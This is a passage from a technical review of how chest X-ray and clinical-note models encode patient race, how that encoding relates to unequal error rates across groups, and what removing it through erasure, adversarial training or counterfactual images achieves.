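The edited images passed several checks. A classifier that separated real X-rays of two racial groups with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 scored only 0.55 to 0.59 when one group consisted of converted images. Another network, trained to distinguish real from generated images, scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Probes recovered race from the altered representations with an AUROC of at most 0.55, compared with up to 0.89 before the change.

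None of these checks establishes that the edit preserved the disease. The generator learned which features accompany each race label in hospital data, and these may include smaller effusions, larger hearts or different exposure settings. If it slightly reduces the fluid when it converts a White patient's X-ray to "Black", a diagnostic model should lower its effusion score, and this drop would be mistaken for reliance on race. The check for generated images used only healthy patients, so it could not reveal this problem. The edit clearly affected every classifier's predictions for pleural effusion, which could mean that they all rely on race or that the edit changes the fluid.

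Ma and colleagues warn that the test can fail if the generator doesn't fully separate race from other features or if it alters anatomy, and they recommend that radiologists inspect the images. An auditor could add a control by regenerating each X-ray with the patient's own recorded race. Any change in the prediction would then come from the generator, so only a larger change after converting the X-ray to another race would count as evidence about race.

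Edited images can also help show what a race classifier responds to. The 2023 study that counted views also generated altered X-rays that raised or lowered such a classifier's score. In one set, the collarbones sat lower relative to the top of the lungs as the score for "Black" rose. That could reflect anatomy, but posture and the angle of the beam also change where the collarbones appear. The experts who reviewed the changes warned about unequal access to care and suggested comparing where the images were taken and how many images each patient had.

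### Comparing which regions two models use

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares the image regions that models rely on instead of editing the image. Its method, OSCAR, needs three networks: the diagnostic model under audit, a model that predicts the sensitive attribute, and a model that makes the same diagnosis but was trained on data in which the attribute and the disease are unrelated.

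For each network, an attribution method estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the output. OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all images. It then measures how similarly the audited model and the attribute model rank the regions, using a partial correlation that removes from both rankings whatever the balanced model's ranking predicts and correlates the rest.

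Achara and colleagues tested this with sex rather than race. In one experiment, they trained models to detect pleural effusion on 10,000 CheXpert images in which nearly all the women had an effusion and nearly all the men had none. On balanced test data, accuracy in the worst group was 26% for one network design and 35% for another, so the models had clearly learned the shortcut. The partial correlation was about 0.9 for the first design and 0.8 for the second, and it fell towards zero as the team made the training data more balanced.

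A probe would have been a poor measure of this change. With the first design, its AUROC for recovering sex was 0.924 on the biased model and 0.909 on the balanced model. With the second, the AUROC fell more, from 0.877 to 0.758, but remained far above chance.

A test that erases a single linear direction can miss a strong shortcut. In the same experiment, removing the direction for sex from the biased models did not affect their classification performance, even though the training data had made them rely on sex. The models may have held the same information in other directions, or sex and effusion may have become too entangled during training for one direction to separate them.

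One weakness of OSCAR is that two models can use the same region for different reasons. For example, fluid and breast tissue both affect the lower part of a chest X-ray. OSCAR also requires roughly aligned images and attribution maps that reflect what the network uses. It computes *p*-values by shuffling the regions, which treats neighbouring regions as independent. Their attributions tend to be similar, so the *p*-values may be too small.

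Race would be a difficult case for this method. Gichoya and colleagues could black out any one of nine squares of an X-ray with little effect on race prediction. If the signal is spread that evenly, the regions differ too little to rank reliably, and a low correlation would not rule out a shortcut.

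## Relating encoded race to unequal errors, and the effects of removing it

Encoded race is a practical problem if it causes a model to make more mistakes for one group than for another. Some researchers have tested for this link by comparing the errors of models that encode race more and less strongly. Others have changed or removed the race information and measured the errors again. Their results conflict, partly because they measured errors in different ways.

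### Learning one group's biased labels

Suppose doctors overlook a disease more often in Black patients than in White patients, so more of the sick Black patients are labelled healthy in the training data. A model can learn this difference between the groups only if it can tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain this with the law of total probability. For an image *x*, a label *y* and groups *a*,

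*p*(*y*|*x*) = Σₐ *p*(*y*|*x*, *a*) *p*(*a*|*x*)

The first factor is the probability that a patient in group *a* with this image has the label, and the second is the probability that a patient with this image belongs to group *a*.

Take a kind of X-ray for which 80% of patients truly have the disease, whatever their race. Doctors diagnose every sick White patient but only three quarters of the sick Black patients, so the label is positive for 80% of White and 60% of Black patients. If 85% of patients are White and the image gives no clue to race, the model predicts 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.6, or 0.77, for everyone. The more clearly an image indicates that the patient is Black, the closer the prediction gets to 0.6:

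| Probability that the patient is Black, given the image | Predicted probability of disease |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.15 (no clue) | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.60 |

At a treatment threshold of 0.65, the model would miss the Black patients it can identify as Black, even though they are as likely to be ill as the others.

Jones and Glocker tested this mechanism on 11 pairings of a medical image dataset with a patient attribute. They first trained networks to predict the attribute from the images. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in MIMIC's chest X-rays. For distinguishing White from non-White patients, it was 0.94 in CheXpert and 0.95 in MIMIC. They then relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained ten disease models on these labels and ten on the original labels, and tested all of them on the original labels.

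When the attribute was hard to predict (AUROC below 0.9), the false labels did not significantly reduce accuracy for either group. The more easily the networks could predict the attribute, the more accuracy fell for the mislabelled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected. Only the labels differed between the two sets of models, so this is good evidence that the mechanism can operate. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers created the bias themselves.

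Measuring AUROC among Black patients, a common check, would miss this kind of harm, even if it used the true diagnoses. If the model can identify every Black patient, all their predicted probabilities are three quarters of what they should be, which leaves their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. The extra missed diagnoses would appear only once a hospital applied a threshold.

### Models that encode race more strongly

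The largest study to report a link between encoding and unequal errors is Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC's chest X-rays, using six training methods and many settings. Each network detected one of four findings, and the team examined age, sex, race, and race combined with sex. They measured encoding with a linear probe on each frozen network, and inequality by comparing how often the network missed the disease in each group or, for "no finding", how often it declared sick patients healthy.

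Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger gaps:

| Finding and attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|
| No finding, age | 0.82 |
| No finding, race and sex | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly, age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion, race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax, sex | 0.59 |

The article's text gives correlations for only these five of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute. Yang and colleagues conclude that medical imaging AI "leverages demographic shortcuts", although they also note that a model may encode an attribute without using it. The correlations can't show whether the models use the attributes they encode, because a training setting could strengthen the encoding and separately widen the gap.

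The study's results at other hospitals are more useful to a developer. Yang and colleagues tested the MIMIC networks on five other collections and found that small gaps in Boston did not reliably predict small gaps elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps at the other sites.

They then compared eight rules for choosing a network using only Boston data, considering only networks that detected disease about as well as the best one. Choosing the network from which the attribute was hardest to recover led to smaller gaps at the other sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods, DANN gave the smallest average gap there. It trains the encoder against a second network, called an adversary, that tries to predict the attribute from the representation.

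This finding applies mainly to age and sex. Of the five other collections, only CheXpert records race, so only four of the 42 comparisons concern race alone and four concern race combined with sex. The evidence is also weaker than the reported *p*-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. A rank test on two sets of 42 results can't give a value much below 10⁻²⁴. The team evidently applied the test to 1,000 bootstrap resamples of these results, and drawing more resamples would have made the value smaller.

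### Varying the encoding on purpose

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) came closer to a causal test in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. Their method, ShorT, gives a disease model a second head that predicts the sensitive attribute during training, and the training signal from this head also adjusts the encoder. Multiplying this signal by a positive number strengthens the encoder's representation of the attribute, while a negative multiplier suppresses it. The team trained 125 models, using 25 multipliers with five random starts each. They then trained a linear probe for the attribute on each frozen encoder and calculated the rank correlation between the probe's score and the inequality in error rates.

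Among CheXpert's Black and White patients, models that encoded race more strongly had less equal error rates for cardiomegaly (correlation 0.469). Some models were fairer than the original without a lower AUROC. This is better evidence than a comparison of models that happen to differ, because the researchers changed the encoding themselves. But suppressing race, like erasing it, may also suppress features correlated with it, so the result doesn't identify which of these affected the errors.

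Brown and colleagues checked the method with age and pleural effusion in a third collection of chest X-rays. They dropped some patients to make one training set in which patients with an effusion were about 11 years older than the others, and another in which the ages were similar. The strength of age encoding correlated with inequality in the first set (0.67) but not significantly in the second (−0.12). In the original data, the correlation was 0.22.

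The same experiment shows why a probe's score is a poor guide to fairness. Some models from each training set encoded age about equally well, with probes estimating it to within 8.5 to 9.5 years on average. Among these models, error rates differed by 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on the balanced set and by 47% for those trained on the biased set.

The team also found unequal errors that the encoding did not seem to explain. A skin-disease model encoded age strongly and detected acne less well in older patients, who rarely have it. Changing the age encoding did not consistently change the inequality (*p* = 0.07). The team suggests that acne may look different in older people, or that the labels or images may be worse for them. If so, removing age from the representation would not address the cause of the unequal errors.

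ShorT tests whether encoding affects fairness but doesn't measure the size of the effect. It needs multipliers that produce a wide range of encoding, and groups large enough for stable error rates.

### Gaps at a shared threshold

A group can have more errors even if the model separates its sick and healthy patients as well as it does for everyone else. Suppose that, in two groups, healthy patients' scores follow a bell curve around 0 and sick patients' scores a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. In the second group, however, every score is 0.3 lower. A threshold of 1.16 then gives these results:

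| Group | AUROC | Sick patients detected | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.92 | 80% | 12% |
| Second | 0.92 | 71% | 7% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.86 for the second group would remove both differences without any change to the model.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found racial differences in false-positive rates but not in AUROC, and its results indicate that this pattern is common in chest X-ray models. The study fitted logistic regressions to frozen representations from nine public encoders and gave each model one threshold, set to detect 80% of positive images in the validation data. In MIMIC, the highest and lowest false-positive rates among racial groups typically differed by 12 percentage points, compared with about 4 expected by chance. In CheXpert, the difference was 6 points, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

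Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed findings. Among MIMIC patients under 40, the models typically falsely flagged 13 of 100 negative X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28 of 100 from White patients. But they detected the finding in only 50 of 100 positive X-rays from Hispanic patients, compared with 70 of 100 from White patients. An auditor who looked only at false alarms would have concluded that the models worked better for Hispanic patients.

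The study recommends examining the threshold before retraining a model, but it did not test this remedy. Using separate thresholds for racial groups would also make each decision depend explicitly on the patient's recorded race.

Although AUROC did not differ significantly, moderate differences could have gone undetected. In MIMIC, the typical difference was 0.060, and only differences above about 0.082 would have been significant.

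Nor does the pattern rule out encoded race as a cause. Biased labels in one group would also leave the AUROC normal and lower that group's scores. A comparison of encoders in the same study is more damaging to a simple link. The typical racial difference in false-positive rates within a hospital was almost the same whichever encoder produced the representations:

| Encoder | Difference in false-positive rates |
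|---|---|
| Public encoders | 0.092 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.093 |
| Trained on racially balanced data | 0.096 |
| Trained on reports without demographic terms | 0.092 |
| Trained on reports that name race, sex and age | 0.102 |

If race information acquired in training caused these differences, the untrained encoder should have had smaller ones. But Glocker's team found that even an untrained encoder contains some race information. The heads could also have learned bias in the labels through the small amount of race information that every encoder retains. The table therefore counts against the idea that stronger encoding means larger gaps, but encoding could still have some effect.

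### Erasing race, sex and age together

Askari and Golnari tested the link by removing the information. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from frozen representations of CheXpert images, then trained new heads, small neural networks, on the result. For each group, they measured how often the model declared sick patients healthy and subtracted the rate in the largest group:

| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | After | RAD-DINO, before | After |
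|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

Erasure clearly shrank the gap for patients under 40 with both encoders. With BiomedCLIP, that gap fell by 0.113 (interval 0.073 to 0.153). The gap between Black and White patients roughly halved with BiomedCLIP, but the interval for that change included zero, and the gap barely changed with RAD-DINO. Erasure also lowered overall AUROC by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO.

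The interval for race is wide partly because it rests on only three runs with different random splits of the patients. Even a clear fall would have been hard to attribute to race, because the same operation also erased age. Black patients in CheXpert are younger on average than White patients, so a model that stops underdiagnosing younger patients would also underdiagnose fewer Black patients. An auditor would have to erase race and age separately to distinguish their effects.

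Some race information remained after erasure. A linear probe recovered race with an AUROC of 0.51 from BiomedCLIP and 0.54 from RAD-DINO, but a small neural network reached 0.59 and 0.67. The new heads were also neural networks, so they could have used that information.

Erasure did not help every group. With BiomedCLIP, the rate for patients aged 80 and over went from 0.027 below that of the largest group to 0.035 above it. The study also examined privacy and found that, after erasure, an attacker could tell whether a patient was in the training data about as easily as before.

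### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in whether they trained the encoder and in how they measured errors:

| Study | Encoder | Measure | Result for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Trained on the finding | Missed diagnoses | Gap grows with encoding |
| Brown and colleagues | Trained, race encoding varied | Missed diagnoses and false alarms | Inequality grows with encoding |
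| *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* | Frozen | AUROC and false alarms | Only false alarms differ clearly, with every encoder |
| Askari and Golnari | Frozen | Sick patients declared healthy | Smaller gap after erasure, uncertain |
| Kim and colleagues | Frozen | AUROC | Gap unchanged after removal |

The choice of measure can explain part of the conflict. Kim and colleagues measured the gap in AUROC. If race information mainly shifts one group's scores up or down, removing it would hardly change that gap, even if it greatly changed the number of missed diagnoses.

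Freezing the encoder may be another part of the explanation. During full training, an encoder can adapt to any association between race and the labels, to a degree that depends on the settings. Every head on a frozen encoder instead receives the same race information, much of it unrelated to the task. But freezing can't be the whole explanation, because erasing information from frozen representations did reduce the age gaps.

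The gap in error rates also depends on the threshold. In the example of the two bell curves, the second group's rate of missed diagnoses exceeds the first group's by 2 percentage points at a threshold of 0, 9 points at 1.16 and 12 points at 2, with the same model and representation in all three cases. Yang and colleagues chose thresholds that maximised the F1 score, separately for each combination of data, finding, training method and attribute, while Askari and Golnari maximised Youden's *J*. If the chosen threshold changes along with the encoding, the gap can change even if the race information has no effect on the scores.

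None of these studies varied the three factors one at a time. An auditor could do so by removing only race from networks like those of Yang and colleagues, then comparing the groups' AUROCs and their error rates at a fixed overall detection rate.

### Training an encoder to hide race

Erasure changes representations after the encoder has produced them, while adversarial training, as in DANN, tries to keep the encoder from including the information.

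In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to the language model BERT, which they trained on clinical notes from MIMIC. They trained an adversary to infer the patient's gender from the token that summarises each passage, and at the same time trained BERT to predict missing words and to make the adversary fail. They then froze BERT and used it for 57 prediction tasks, such as predicting death in hospital or kidney disease.

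The share of true cases that the model detected differed significantly between men and women in 13 tasks before adversarial training and in nine afterwards. The number of tasks with a significant difference in the share of non-cases correctly cleared stayed at 20. A new classifier could still predict gender from the representations with an AUROC of 0.87, down from 0.92, so adversarial training had removed only a little of the information about gender.

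For ethnicity, the overall number of significant differences rose slightly, from 34 to 37. The team compared each group with whichever other group differed from it most:

| Group | Tasks with a gap, before | Of these, worse for the group | Tasks with a gap, after | Of these, worse for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Black | 5 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Hispanic | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
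| White | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Other | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

These counts don't correct for the number of tests. The number of tasks in which the model did worse for Black patients fell from four to two, but the corrected number appears to have been two both before and after. (The appendix appears to have swapped the headings for corrected and uncorrected counts, since the figures under "corrected" match the uncorrected ones in the main text.) A count of significant results is also a crude measure, because a gap can shrink considerably and remain significant.

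Zhang and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too weak for a model as large as BERT. Race information could also have reached the clinical predictions through layers the adversary did not receive, since it received only the last layer of the summary token while the predictions used the last four. The failure is therefore better evidence about this attempt at removal than about what would happen if race were absent.

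Sarullo and Swamidass (2024), in *Understanding and mitigating the impact of race with adversarial autoencoders*, report more success with an adversarial variational autoencoder. The autoencoder compresses each patient's data into a short list of numbers from which a second network can reconstruct the data, and its training discourages the list from revealing self-reported race. They conclude that their method removes race information while keeping the information needed for accurate predictions. An auditor would still have to compare error rates between groups, because high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee equal error rates.

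Developers can also train a model on modified copies of the images, which is called image augmentation. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that this made race harder to detect and improved fairness. The result fits the findings of Yang and colleagues, but augmentation also changes what a model learns about disease, so the improvement in fairness may not come from the weaker race signal.

### Why equal representations can be unfair

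Even removing all information about race from a representation might not be desirable. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) argues that a representation without demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

If a representation has the same distribution in every racial group, the model must flag the same share of each group as ill, even if the disease is more common in one of them. Petersen and colleagues cite a proof that the error rates of two such groups must add up to at least the difference in disease prevalence between them. If 40% of one group and 20% of another are ill and the model flags 30% of each, it wrongly clears at least 10% of the first group and wrongly flags at least 10% of the second. Flagging 40% of each could eliminate errors in the first group but would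 raise the second group's error rate to at least 20%.

An accurate model will usually encode race to some degree. In the study by Gichoya's team, disease labels alone predicted race slightly better than chance, so even a model that reproduced those labels perfectly would encode some race information. The more findings a model predicts, the more information its predictions contain about race.

A developer could instead require equal distributions across groups separately among sick and among healthy patients. This allows for different disease rates and guarantees equal error rates at any shared threshold, but the same score then corresponds to different risks in groups with different disease rates. Suppose 20% of sick patients and 10% of healthy patients receive a certain score, whatever their race. Of the patients with this score, 57% have the disease in a group where 40% are ill, but only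 33% have it in a group where 20% are ill. A doctor who treated the score as a probability would be wrong about at least one group.

Both requirements can also make a model give similar patients different risk scores. Suppose effusions are mostly large in one group and mostly small in the other. To give sick patients in both groups the same distribution of representations, the encoder has to represent some small effusions in the second group like large ones in the first. Two patients with the same amount of fluid then get different scores because of their race. The predictions depend on race even though nobody can recover it from the representation of a sick patient.

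Petersen and colleagues also suggest that encoding race can be useful. A model that learns its own representation could capture only the bodily differences that matter for a diagnosis, on a continuous scale, without sorting patients into social categories. They call this view highly idealised, and it remains speculation. Their practical advice, which is better supported, is to measure performance in each group, balance the training data, collect more data from groups for which the model does badly, and look for biased labels.

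They also accept that removal has uses. A penalty that only weakens the encoding may avoid most of these problems, and matching distributions can help when a model is used at a new site with no labelled data.

### When removal can help

Jones and Glocker turned this last concession into a condition. They call removal effective if it takes away race information that the model would otherwise have encoded, and harmless if it takes away nothing that helps predict the correct label in new patients. They proved that removal cannot be both if the new patients come from the same distribution as the training data. An ordinary model would encode race only if race helped predict the training labels even after accounting for the signs of disease. Race would then also help predict the correct labels for new patients from that distribution, so removing it would lose useful information.

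The proof assumes that ordinary training keeps only information useful for the label, but real encoders, including untrained ones, keep much more. If a prediction head never used the encoded information about race, removing that information leaves its predictions unchanged, so neither its accuracy nor any inequality in its errors changes.

Removing encoded race can improve accuracy when the link between race and the label holds in the training data but not where the model will be used. Jones and Glocker tested this by training models on biased data and testing them on unbiased data. The bias was in how the disease looked, how common it was or how it was labelled. When the images clearly revealed the group, as chest X-rays do, methods that remove group information raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group without lowering it for the other. But the same methods made the models substantially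 worse for both groups when the images hardly revealed the group. The results varied considerably with the kind of bias. Yang and colleagues' study also suggests that removal can help in new settings, because models that encoded race weakly had an advantage at new hospitals.

A developer therefore needs to know whether a difference in labels between groups reflects missed diagnoses or a real difference in how common the disease is. In the example at the start, the label was positive for 80% of White and 60% of Black patients with the same kind of X-ray. If doctors missed a quarter of the sick Black patients, hiding race raises a Black patient's predicted probability from 0.60 to 0.77, closer to the true 0.80. But if the doctors were right and the disease is less common among Black patients with such an X-ray, 0.60 was correct, and hiding race leads to unnecessary treatment. The images, labels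 and model are identical in the two cases, so someone has to tell them apart by checking the diagnoses independently, for example by giving a random sample of both groups a more accurate test.
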